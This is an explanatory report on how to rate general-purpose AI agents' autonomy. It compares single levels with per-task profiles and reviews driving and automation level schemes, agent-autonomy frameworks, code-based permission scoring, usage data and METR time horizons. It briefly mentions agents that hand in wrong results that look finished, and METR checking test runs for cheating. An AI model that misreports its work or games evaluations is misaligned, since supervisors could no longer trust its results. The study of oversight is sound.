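# Rating the autonomy of general-purpose AI agents: one number or a profile by task

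## What an autonomy rating claims, and why single levels are disputed

An AI agent is software that works toward a goal over many steps, such as reading files, running programs and clicking through web pages, and uses the results to pick its next action. Most current agents are built around a large language model. A general-purpose agent takes on many kinds of work. An autonomy rating describes how far such an agent can, or is allowed to, get through its work without a person. Buyers, developers and regulators can use the rating to decide how closely someone has to watch the agent.

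Suppose an agent can finish a programming task that would take a skilled engineer ten hours, but fails to book a meeting room through a web page, which takes anyone ten minutes. If someone rates the agent "level 4" on a five-step scale, a manager who reads the rating cannot tell which of these jobs to give it. A rating based on the programming task would be wrong for the browser task, and an average may not fit any task the agent will get. The manager also cannot tell whether the 4 means that the agent usually succeeds without help, or only that its makers let it run without asking permission.

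An agent's *ability to work unaided* is how often it completes a given kind of task correctly without human help. Its *granted autonomy* is how much its designers or operators let it do without human involvement, whatever its ability.

An *autonomy level* is one step on an ordered scale meant to describe an agent's overall independence. It is one kind of *headline number*, which is any single level, score or duration that sums up an agent. The alternative is an *autonomy profile*, which gives a separate rating for each *task group*. A task group is a set of tasks that evaluators rate together because they share a domain, skill, length, level of complexity or required abilities. Each rating comes with its uncertainty and a *success bar*, the success rate an agent must reach to count as able to do the task group. The bar may be 50%, 80% or 99%, and an agent that reaches 50% may fall far short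 of 99%.

### Where levels came from

Engineers were using levels of autonomy long before there were AI agents. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the original ten-level scale in 1978, in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on undersea teleoperators, which are remotely controlled underwater machines. At the lowest level, the human does everything. A few levels up, the computer offers a choice of options, and then recommends one. Further up, it carries out its choice if the human approves, or unless the human vetoes it in time. At the top, it acts without asking. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, points out that such a scale describes the authority relation between human and machine but doesn't specify what the machine is doing. The scale therefore measures how much autonomy a machine is granted, and a machine at level 10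 could still do its job badly.

In 2000 Sheridan himself, with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, split automated work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out) and let each stage have its own level. A hospital could then describe a system with a small profile, recording that it raises alarms by itself, offers no diagnosis, and runs an infusion pump once a doctor has chosen the treatment.

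The best-known autonomy levels are for driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, published its standard J3016 in 2014. Its levels run from 0, no driving automation, to 5, full driving automation, and the US road safety regulator adopted them. J3016 ties a level to an *operational design domain*, meaning the conditions under which the manufacturer designed the feature to work, such as the type of road, the area, the weather and the time of day. A Level 4 feature must drive without a human ready to take over, and must bring the car to a safe stop when something fails, but only inside its domain. A Level 5 feature has no such limits. A Level 4 rating is incomplete without the domain, because a shuttle that circles a business park at walking pace and a taxi that covers a whole city may both be Level 4.

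A footnote in *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga's viewpoint in the *Communications of the ACM*, highlights two further provisions of the standard that matter to anyone who wants to borrow its levels. The levels are "assigned, rather than measured", because they reflect what the manufacturer intended. One system may also offer several features at different levels under different conditions, so strictly speaking the car itself does not have a level.

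Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), a scheme the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed for unmanned vehicles, goes further in this direction. It rates three things separately: how complex the mission is, how difficult the environment is, and how independent of humans the vehicle is in that mission and environment. A vehicle that crosses an empty salt flat with no operator would score high on independence and low on the other two. To rate the programming agent this way, an evaluator would have to specify the job and the setting before rating its independence.

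So the better-made schemes included conditions from early on. Several authors have since written level schemes for AI agents, and what follows applies to those too where they omit such conditions.

### The case against a single scale

In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported on the role of autonomy in military systems. Several organizations had suggested to it that defined levels of autonomy could guide new designs. The task force unanimously found the definitions irrelevant to the real problems and recommended that the department stop debating them. It reasoned that a mission consists of many functions, which change over time and often run at once, and that the division of labour between human and computer can differ from one function to another at any given moment. No single level therefore describes a vehicle in the middle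 of a mission.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) builds a longer argument on the Board's report. It distinguishes two meanings of autonomy: self-sufficiency, which is an entity's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control. A machine can have more of either than of the other. NASA did not fully use its early Mars rovers' capabilities for autonomous action, because a failure would have cost so much, and a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged the rovers instead. The paper calls this under-reliance. The opposite error is over-trust, in which people let a machine run freely in a situation that exceeds its competence. A scale with a single direction cannot represent a machine that is low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness, which is the combination one would most want a rating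 to reveal.

Self-directedness is roughly what this report calls granted autonomy. Self-sufficiency is close to the ability to work unaided, but a success rate on a stated kind of task is narrower than a general capacity to look after oneself. Bradshaw and colleagues, who would probably welcome the narrower measure, argue that self-sufficiency is always relative to a situation. A thermostat can heat a home without supervision but would be useless as an outdoor sensor in the Antarctic. No machine or person performs competently in every task and situation. On this view, a statement that an agent is highly autonomous is incomplete unless it specifies the task and situation.

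The paper lists seven objections to levels, not all equally relevant to ratings. The most serious for ratings is that levels "aren't consistently ordinal", meaning that it is not always clear whether one action belongs above or below another. If the order is in doubt, so is even the weakest use of a level, which is to say that one system is more autonomous than another. A related objection is that a common scale treats reasoning, acting and teamwork as interchangeable amounts of the same thing. The paper also objects that levels give too little guidance to a designer who must turn an analysis of the work into software. That may well be true, but it is not a serious problem for someone who only wants to describe a finished system.

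The autonomy of the drone in Miller's example can only be rated with a list, not a single level. In a mission called "Overfly target", the aircraft takes off, flies to a target, photographs it and finishes up. A supervisor can delegate each part with a different degree of authority, and Miller distinguishes seven, from Full (the machine need not even report back) down to None. The machine might need approval for its take-off plan, have full authority over the flight, only recommend how to take the photograph, and merely inform the supervisor about the closing step. Authority is one of Miller's three dimensions. Another is how abstract the task is. An assistant who can act on "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" has more autonomy than one who needs to be told which booking site to use. The third is how much money, equipment or other resources the machine controls.

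Miller returned to the point in a short reply to David Kaber, an engineer who had spent years developing levels of automation and had opened a discussion in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to the reply's abstract on ScienceGate, dividing a continuous space with many dimensions into blocks amounts to claiming that everything inside a block is alike for the purpose at hand. Miller's counterexample is an e-mail filter. A single level for the whole filter, or even a level for each stage of its components, misrepresents what the filter does and how it interacts with its users. A single filter may block some messages outright, move others to a folder where the user can find them, and learn from the user's corrections. Miller considers simplification productive when it removes detail that distracts from an underlying relationship. But he argues that nobody yet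 knows enough about how people and automation interact to tell which detail is safe to remove, so better models have to come before a good set of levels.

Some of the people who tried levels in practice gave them up. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had begun with rigid, explicit levels for cockpit automation. After some experience with training and operations, several of them concluded that the levels assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist. Pilots switch on the autopilot, the flight director and the automatic throttle independently and in different combinations. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suits the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on oil drilling where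 a speaker asked whether anyone in the audience was finding levels useful, and nobody said yes. The airlines are stronger evidence than a single audience, because they had a working scheme and a reason to keep it.

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues raise a different objection to the family of design methods that uses levels of autonomy to benchmark machine performance and allocate tasks. Their alternative, coactive design, starts from interdependence, meaning what people and machines need from each other while they work together. Bradshaw and colleagues note that few things trouble a fast-moving human team more than a colleague who can do tasks alone but cannot coordinate with anybody. Two agents might each complete 70% of a group of tasks unaided, but when stuck, one stops and reports the problem while the other hands in a wrong result that looks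 finished. A supervisor would much prefer the first, but neither a level nor a profile of success rates would show the difference.

Canellas and Haga argue that the omission has already led to deaths on the road. At Level 2 of J3016, the car steers and controls its speed, while the human must supervise at all times and take over immediately when needed. They call this a textbook case of leftover allocation, in which engineers automate what they can and assume that a person will do the rest. Engineers have known since the 1950s that nobody can keep up a monitoring task for long, and a driver who only monitors loses track of the situation. The viewpoint opens with the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla hit a highway barrier in California in March 2018. The company blamed his inattention. Canellas and Haga show that a level can correctly describe how work is divided between human and machine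 without addressing whether the human can do their share. Their argument is about legal liability, though, and they do not show that a different classification would have prevented the crash.

### Whether levels predict anything

A crude scale may still earn its keep if it predicts something useful. Here the defenders of levels have data. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues of 18 experiments in which people worked with more or less automation. They ordered the conditions of each experiment by "degree of automation". A system has a higher degree if it works at a higher level within one of the four stages, or if it also takes over a later stage. For each experiment they then computed Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. In its basic form it is

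τ = (C − D) / (number of pairs),

where C counts the pairs of conditions that the two rankings put in the same order and D the pairs that they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to +1.

Degree of automation correlated on average at +0.51 with performance while everything worked (16 studies), and at −0.34 with performance after the automation failed and the operator had to do the task by hand (nine studies). Operators' awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation rose (−0.29). Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. It looked strongest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average correlations were +0.68 with performance while everything worked and −0.90 with performance after a failure. At least two of the six didn't measure performance after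 a failure, so the −0.90 rests on very little data.

This result supports a one-dimensional quantity, but the ordering works only under a restriction stated in the analysis. The method cannot order two systems if one automates an early stage heavily and the other automates a later stage lightly, and none of the 18 experiments contained such a pair. The evidence therefore supports ranking systems when one automates at least as much as the other at every stage, but not when each is ahead at some stage.

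Jamieson and Skraaning also object that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and they doubt that results from people with a few hours' training carry over to control rooms and cockpits. They compare those four studies with their own experiment, which used licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scope simulator. Across the five, the correlations with routine performance are −0.82, 0, 0, +1 and 0, an average of about 0.04. In their own experiment, the operators' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, the reverse of the prediction.

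That warning is fair but weaker than it looks. The method counts every difference that is not statistically significant as a tie, so a zero may mean either that there was no effect or that the study had too few participants to detect one, and expert operators are hard to recruit in large numbers. More importantly, only one of the five studies has an entry for primary-task performance after a breakdown. The comparison therefore offers evidence on whether automation helps experts in routine work, but almost no evidence on whether more automation hurts them when it fails.

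The two camps then argued over this gap. Jamieson and Skraaning published a full-scope simulator study as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues responded with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, accepting in the title that the effect was absent but denying that the experiment had tested the trade-off. Degree of automation seems to predict performance in simple laboratory tasks, as Jamieson and Skraaning concede, but whether it does so for experts in complex work still seems unsettled.

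Kaber accepts much of the criticism of the data but, by Jamieson and Skraaning's account, keeps levels because they are convenient and designers have nothing better yet. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), he calls for finer descriptions of how people respond at each level, both in normal conditions and when things go wrong. He would also revise the driving levels. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, his version of Level 3 has the human do more of the navigation, monitoring and intervention than SAE's does. Wickens, in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), likewise thinks that changes to the degree-of-automation model can meet some of the concerns about its use in design.

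Kaber's 2019 talk also sorts design methods by the project phase in which they help. He lists levels under early concept and detailed design, and other methods, such as coactive design, under testing and operation. This supports using levels to sketch a system before it exists, but gives little support for using them to grade a system that is already running. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, also keeps levels, but sets them separately for each function and lets the level for a given task change over time.

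### What the critique defeats

Most of these objections apply to levels stated without their conditions. Raters can avoid confusing ability with permission by specifying which one they are rating. They can remove the dependence on task and situation, or at least make it explicit, by naming a task group and a setting, as J3016 does with its operational design domain. A claim such as "completes 80% of bug fixes of this kind, in this codebase, without help" is a single number, and nothing in Bradshaw and colleagues or in Miller counts against it.

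The argument from many dimensions is more serious, because better labelling does not answer it. In an invented example, agent A completes 95% of a test's programming tasks and 40% of its browser tasks, agent B completes 75% of each, and agent C completes 60% and 30%. Any average that gives both kinds of task some weight correctly puts C last, since A and B both beat it on both kinds. The order of A and B depends on the weights. With equal weights, B leads by 75 to 67.5. If programming counts for 80% of the work, A leads by 84 to 75. A headline number can therefore rank two agents when one is at least as good as the other on every kind of task, the same restriction that applied to degree of automation. Otherwise, the ranking is relative to a particular mix of work, and the number is not misleading if that mix is reported with it. A *time horizon* is the task length, measured in skilled-human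 working time, at which an agent's predicted success rate equals the success bar. It has a clear unit and an explicit bar, but it also depends on which tasks went into it.

The dispute over prediction matters less here than its intensity suggests. Those experiments concerned granted autonomy. They varied how much the automation did and measured the effects on the people working with it. A correlation in them, weak or strong, is not evidence for or against a measured score of what an agent can do unaided. Such a score needs to be checked separately against the work it is supposed to predict.

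The interdependence objection applies to every kind of rating so far, including profiles, unless evaluators also record how an agent fails and whether it asks for help in time. That is a reason to measure more, but it doesn't justify reporting a single level alone. The manager who has a meeting room to book needs to know the 40% figure and can't recover it from an average of 84.

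## Deciding what to rate: ability, permission or observed use

Before picking a scale, a rater has to decide whether to rate an agent's ability, permission or observed use. Ability is what the agent can do unaided, which the rater measures by testing it without help. Permission is the autonomy the agent has been granted, which the rater can find in its settings and in the rules of the organisation that runs it. Observed use includes how long the agent runs before someone steps in, how often people correct it, and what jobs they give it. These three can differ for the same agent on the same task.

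A hypothetical agent in a firm's accounts department matches supplier invoices to purchase orders and prepares the payments. The firm first tests it on 200 old invoices without human help, and it gets 184 right, so its ability on this task is 92%. Company rules require a clerk to approve every payment, so its permission is low. In its first month the agent prepares 1,000 payments. The clerks correctly reject 30 and approve the other 970 unchanged. Judged by use, 97% of its payments need no correction.

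If the test invoices were typical, about 80 of the 1,000 payments were wrong and the clerks missed 50 of them. All 80 would go out if the clerks stopped checking, but a manager who reads the 97% as ability will expect only about 30 wrong payments a month. The firm might well keep its approval rule for an agent that was right 99% of the time, because it is hard to get money back, so a buyer from another firm could be misled by taking the rule as a sign that the agent is weak. The 92% alone doesn't justify letting the agent pay unsupervised, because that decision also depends on what a wrong payment costs.

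Suppose the agent also handles disputed invoices, where it has to work out who made the mistake and write to the supplier. In tests it gets only 40% of these right. Such an agent is *jagged*, meaning that its competence varies sharply between tasks that look alike to people. The published schemes for AI agents differ in whether they rate ability, permission or observed use, and in how they would account for the gap between 92% and 40%.

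### Levels of ability

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an influential set of levels for progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the scheme's two main dimensions. Performance is how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the five levels above Level 0, which covers systems without AI: Emerging, Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (the 90th), Virtuoso (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Morris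 and colleagues grade autonomy separately, as a dimension that concerns how people and the system interact.

The levels therefore rate ability by comparison with people, not by success rate, and converting between the two requires more data. An agent that gets 92% of matched invoices right falls below the 50th percentile if most clerks get 97% right, while an agent that gets 40% of disputes right might count as Expert if most clerks fail at them. A manager who wants to know how many payments will be wrong needs the success rate.

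A jagged agent's rating depends heavily on whether the rater uses the narrow or the general version of the levels. A narrow rating applies to a clearly scoped set of tasks, so a rater could give the accounts agent one level for matching and another for disputes. A general rating of Competent requires the 50th percentile on most tasks but doesn't identify the tasks that fall short, so two agents could both earn it and fail at entirely different tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that how percentiles convert to levels needs further specification, and that there is no fixed procedure for changing the choice of benchmarks over time. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the scheme with a taxonomy of cognitive abilities, an approach that belongs with ratings of the abilities that tasks require.

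### A scale that mixes ability with permission

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose a scale of generality instead of Morris and colleagues' distinction between narrow and general. A G.0 system can't do a task in any domain, a G.1 system has mastered one task, such as a single game, a G.3 system succeeds in several different domains, and a G.5 system can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks. They also propose an autonomy scale from A.0 to A.5, adapted from the driving levels. At A.2 the system can carry out a range of tasks while the principal (the person or people in charge) stays engaged and ready to take control. At A.3 it can do most tasks independently but relies on the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it can do all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and the principal keeps oversight in case those circumstances don't hold.

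Most of these definitions describe both what the system can do and what the human does, and the two parts can suggest different levels for the same agent. The accounts agent can match most invoices by itself, which suggests A.3 or A.4, but a clerk must be involved in every payment, which suggests A.2. The choice matters because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would use the level to guide oversight, with periodic review perhaps enough at A.1 and continuous monitoring with a way to override the agent at A.4. A rater who considered only ability would prescribe heavy monitoring for an agent that already can't pay anyone without a signature.

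Each system gets an "agentic profile" that rates generality, goal complexity (how far the system can break a goal into parts and balance them) and efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings, and how consequential those surroundings are) as well as autonomy. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic that could use software tools, both score A.3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo scores 1 for generality, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for efficacy, while Claude scores 3, 4 and 3.

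That is much better than A.3 alone, but it profiles properties rather than task groups. The accounts agent would get one value for autonomy and one for generality, with no success rate for either of its jobs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognise that the profile of a single underlying model may vary hugely with its tools and environment, although their four worked profiles each cover a whole system. A rater could apply the same reasoning to tasks and draw up one profile for matching and one for disputes.

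### Permission as a design decision

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) separate autonomy from ability by using "autonomy" to mean the autonomy that developers grant an agent through its design. An agent that only runs calculations in the background all day, with nobody watching, therefore has high autonomy even though it can do very little. Their five levels correspond to five roles for the user. To show that ability can stay fixed while the level changes, they follow one agent, with the same model and tools, as it handles a single request to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

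| Level | User's role | How the agent and user handle the request |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research. The agent suggests searches, and summarises or writes code on request. |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over at any point. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks for the user's expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over. |
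| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only for obstacles such as a missing password, or for approval of consequential actions. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity logs or switch it off. |

The difference between L3 and L4 can be subtle. Before writing a report, an L3 agent may ask what the user wants the report to do, whereas an L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it.

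These levels are useful for telling people when they will have to act, which some seem to find difficult to judge. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. But the levels don't show how an agent's ability varies between tasks. The accounts agent could run at L4 for both matched and disputed invoices, even if 92% of the work the clerk signs off is good for matched invoices and only 40% for disputed ones. Its developers could set L4 for matched invoices and L2 for disputed ones, but they would then need to publish both levels.

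Feng and colleagues also propose *autonomy certificates*. A developer would give an outside body, perhaps a government institute or a nonprofit, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests and then certify the maximum level at which the agent may operate. The certificate would hold only for a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, so adding a tool for editing databases, for example, would require renewal. Other developers could use certificates to decide which agents to combine, since a team of only L1 agents, for instance, would be left waiting for instructions.

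One proposed way to test an agent's level is an *assisted evaluation*. The tester sets a success bar, T, and first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it is L5. If not, the tester repeats the run with a standby user who only approves or rejects, as at L4, then with one who also gives advice, as at L3, and so on down the levels. The agent is rated at the first level where it reaches T. Because an agent could need five rounds to be rated L1, the proposal includes starting from a guess at its level.

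With T at 80%, the accounts agent fails the first round because of the disputes. Suppose it passes only once a clerk explains how each supplier usually makes mistakes. The whole set then gets L3, including the matched invoices, for which the agent needed no help. Separate evaluations would give L5 for matching and L3 for disputes. Even with separate evaluations, an agent can fail the unaided round because it can't do the work, or because its developers built it to wait for an approval that nobody is there to give. Readers should be able to tell which it was from the tester's log of each intervention, but the level itself still mixes ability with permission.

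Still, the evaluation detects risk that an unaided test misses. Some AI companies' safety policies treat an agent's ability to complete certain tasks autonomously, such as earning its own revenue, as a threshold for higher risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent which fails alone but succeeds after one click on "approve" poses a similar risk to one that needs no click. A pass-or-fail result from an unaided test would put only the second agent over the threshold.

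### Reading permission from the code

Running an agent to find out how independently it works is costly and sometimes risky. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried reading its *orchestration code* instead, which is the software around the language model that passes it inputs, carries out its requests and controls when the agent stops. They scored applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. The two impact attributes are what actions the agent can take and how far its environment confines it. The three oversight attributes are whether developers fixed the sequence of steps in advance, whether the agent consults a person, and whether anyone can see what it is doing.

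Much of the scoring depends on specific settings. AutoGen has a parameter for human input that can be set to "always", "terminate" or "never". An agent set to "always" asks for input after each step and scores lower than one set to "never". For the environment, raters check whether the application runs inside a container, which isolates the agent's code so that it can't directly alter the rest of the computer.

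Three researchers scored ten applications this way and agreed on a final score for each. Eight of the ten scored higher on actions, mostly because they let the agent run arbitrary code, and seven scored higher on the human-input attribute. None scored higher on observability, since all kept at least some logs. Cihon and colleagues measured agreement between the raters with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.64 overall, but only 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. The low figure for actions is worrying because an agent's possible effects on the world are a large part of what a regulator would want to know. Developers add their own tools and use other frameworks alongside AutoGen, which makes the available actions hard to determine from the code.

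The method rates the permission that developers built into the agent. It gives five scores rather than one, so an agent with wide powers and close supervision looks different from one with narrow powers and no supervision. It can't detect jaggedness. If the firm replaced the accounts agent's language model with a much weaker one, the success rates would fall but every score would stay the same. Feng and colleagues regard code inspection as a reasonable preliminary check, but object that it doesn't capture how the agent and its user interact. Cihon and colleagues themselves acknowledge that they can't say whether an agent that asks for approval after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that asks after every mouse click.

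### Two ratings side by side

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, all of whom work at the oil company ExxonMobil, give each system two levels. Capability runs from C1, a model or tool that returns results when someone calls it, to C5, a system that can run an entire operation. In between, C2 can help people decide, C3 can complete tasks that people define, and C4 can plan and complete open-ended work from a goal. Allowed autonomy runs from A1, where the agent does one small task each time a person invokes it, to A5, where it acts on delegated authority within policies set beforehand. At A2 it only advises. At A3 it acts under supervision, and at A4 it pursues a goal within fixed constraints while nobody checks the individual steps. (Their A3 is not the A.3 of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel.)

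Capability sets a ceiling, so a C3 system can have at most A3. Reviewers then lower the allowed level until they find the risk acceptable, and if even A1 is too risky, the company doesn't deploy the system.

Zheng and colleagues apply this to two systems in use at the company. The first repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A supervising agent takes a request such as "find and fix data gaps" and passes it to specialised agents that locate the gap, diagnose the cause and start the repair. Each of these agents is C3, but they rate the combination C4 because it pursues a compound goal. It runs at A3, with a person approving consequential actions, because a bad repair can corrupt data that other systems depend on. The second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but can only advise (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once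 it is installed in a well.

A rating such as "C4/A3" lists capability and permission separately, so a reader can't mistake a tight rule for weak ability. But the capability level describes the kind of work a system does, such as planning or combining tools, not how often it does that work correctly. An agent that completes open-ended work correctly 92% of the time and one that does so 40% of the time could both be C4, and Zheng and colleagues give no success rates for their two systems. Permission can vary by workflow within a system. They expect that individual workflows in the second system may move up to A3 as automatic checks improve, while the system as a whole stays at C3. They say the deployments demonstrate that the framework manages risk effectively, but without error rates or a comparison, the examples show only that a company can apply it.

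### What people let agents do

None of these schemes records what happens once people start using an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this with two sets of data. The first is sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which the researchers could follow from start to finish. The second is a sample of 998,481 *tool calls*, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message, by agents that other organisations had built on Claude. This set covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could see each action only in isolation. They couldn't read either set because of privacy rules, so Claude classified the data.

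They measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for people with around ten sessions. A rater would conclude that experienced users grant more autonomy from the approval figures alone, but less from the interruption figures alone. Anthropic attributes the pattern to people switching from checking each action beforehand to watching the work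 and stepping in when necessary. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

These numbers are a limited guide to a general-purpose agent, because software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls and no other field for more than a few percent. Programming is also unusually easy to supervise, because people can run the code and see whether it works. If an agent's ability is uneven across tasks, its worst tasks may hardly appear in use data, because people tend to stop giving an agent work that it does badly.

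High autonomy in use doesn't mean the work is difficult. Claude rated the autonomy of each tool call from 1 to 10. Automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6 and routine checks that a computer system was running averaged 8.0, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2.

The 45 minutes should not be compared with a time horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Those five hours are the time a skilled person would need, while the 45 minutes are the time the agent ran, so their ratio of about 15% is not the share of the model's ability that people use. If Claude finished a five-hour task in 20 minutes, the turn would count as 20 minutes. Anthropic offers a mode that generates output 2.5 times faster, which could shorten a 45-minute turn to as little as 18 minutes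 without changing the work done. The time horizon also marks the point where half of the attempts succeed, whereas the 99.9th percentile includes long turns that ended in failure. Finally, METR tests without human interaction or real consequences, while users of Claude Code can interrupt at any moment.

Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, but still concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It notes that the longest turns grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Both this pattern and the fall in interventions fit an overhang. But Anthropic also notes that more ambitious tasks, a changing group of users or a better product could lengthen turns, and many short turns are short because the user asked for something small. An overhang seems plausible, but these data don't measure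 its size.

The follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It measures autonomy by who makes the decisions. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A single autonomy score would have hidden that split. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, with about eight when users kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude controlled the planning.

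The same agent also did different amounts of work for different people. A prompt from someone Claude rated a novice at the task typically led to five actions, and one from an expert led to twelve. Novices reached "verified success", which requires hard evidence such as passing tests or saved code, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people rated intermediate or higher. The comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value and the month, among other things. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert. 77% of novice sessions reached at least partial success, so a session without verified success did not necessarily fail. The rates also don't measure how well the agent works unaided, because a person was steering throughout. Anthropic left out non-interactive sessions, which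 make up a substantial share of activity and are presumably where its agents work with the least supervision.

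## Rating by task length: time horizons and how they differ between domains

A success rate such as the accounts agent's 92% on matched invoices applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. A time horizon applies to a wider range of tasks. METR runs an agent on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results, which predicts the success rate for a five-minute job as well as a five-hour one. But the method works only where agents fail more often at tasks that take people longer. They clearly do on METR's own software tasks, but hardly at all on some other kinds of work.

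### From timed people to a curve

METR starts with tasks that a program can score as passed or failed. Its current set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person from about a second to at most 30 hours.

METR measures a task's length by paying professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long, not 2.5. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The professionals also start each task with no prior knowledge of the project. METR explains on its results page, *Task-Completion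 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

The agent then attempts each task several times, six in METR's latest procedure. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

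Here p is the predicted probability of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Each time t doubles, the odds of success (successes per failure) shrink by a factor of e^β. METR fits h and β separately for each agent and gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. To get a confidence interval, it repeats the fit many times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts.

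Suppose an invented agent has a 50% horizon of 600 minutes in programming, with β = 0.6, roughly the average slope on METR's original tasks. To find its horizon at a success bar of 80%, set p to 0.8. The odds are then 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task has to be 2.31 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. That is a factor of 4.96, and 600 minutes becomes about 121. If the same agent has a horizon of 12 minutes on browser tasks, with the same slope, its 80% horizon there is about 2.4 minutes. (Some METR notes use natural logarithms inside the formula, which turns the same slope into about 0.87.)

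For a ten-minute task, the formula predicts 97% success in programming and 54% in the browser. A manager who knew only that the agent had a ten-hour horizon would wrongly expect it to book the meeting room almost every time.

Even within one domain, an agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, all the runs had the same outcome, whereas METR's type of statistical model would predict about 60% if runs were independent. So an agent that fails a task near its horizon will often fail it again. A group of tasks chosen only by length also mixes tasks the agent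 can nearly always do with tasks it can nearly never do, and the horizon doesn't show which are which.

### METR's figures for software work

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which estimated time horizons of under four minutes for GPT-4, 121 minutes for o3, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (95% confidence interval 170 to 729 minutes). The new task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

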